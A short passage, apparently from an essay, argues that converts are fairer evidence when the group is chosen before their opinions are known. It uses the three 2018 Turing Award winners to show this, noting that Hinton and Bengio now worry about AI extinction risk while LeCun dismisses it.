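A fairer way to use converts as evidence is to pick a group of people before looking at their opinions, then count how many changed their minds. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are a tiny group of this kind, because they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning rather than their views on whether AI could cause human extinction. Hinton and Bengio have since become seriously concerned, and LeCun calls the fear ridiculous.
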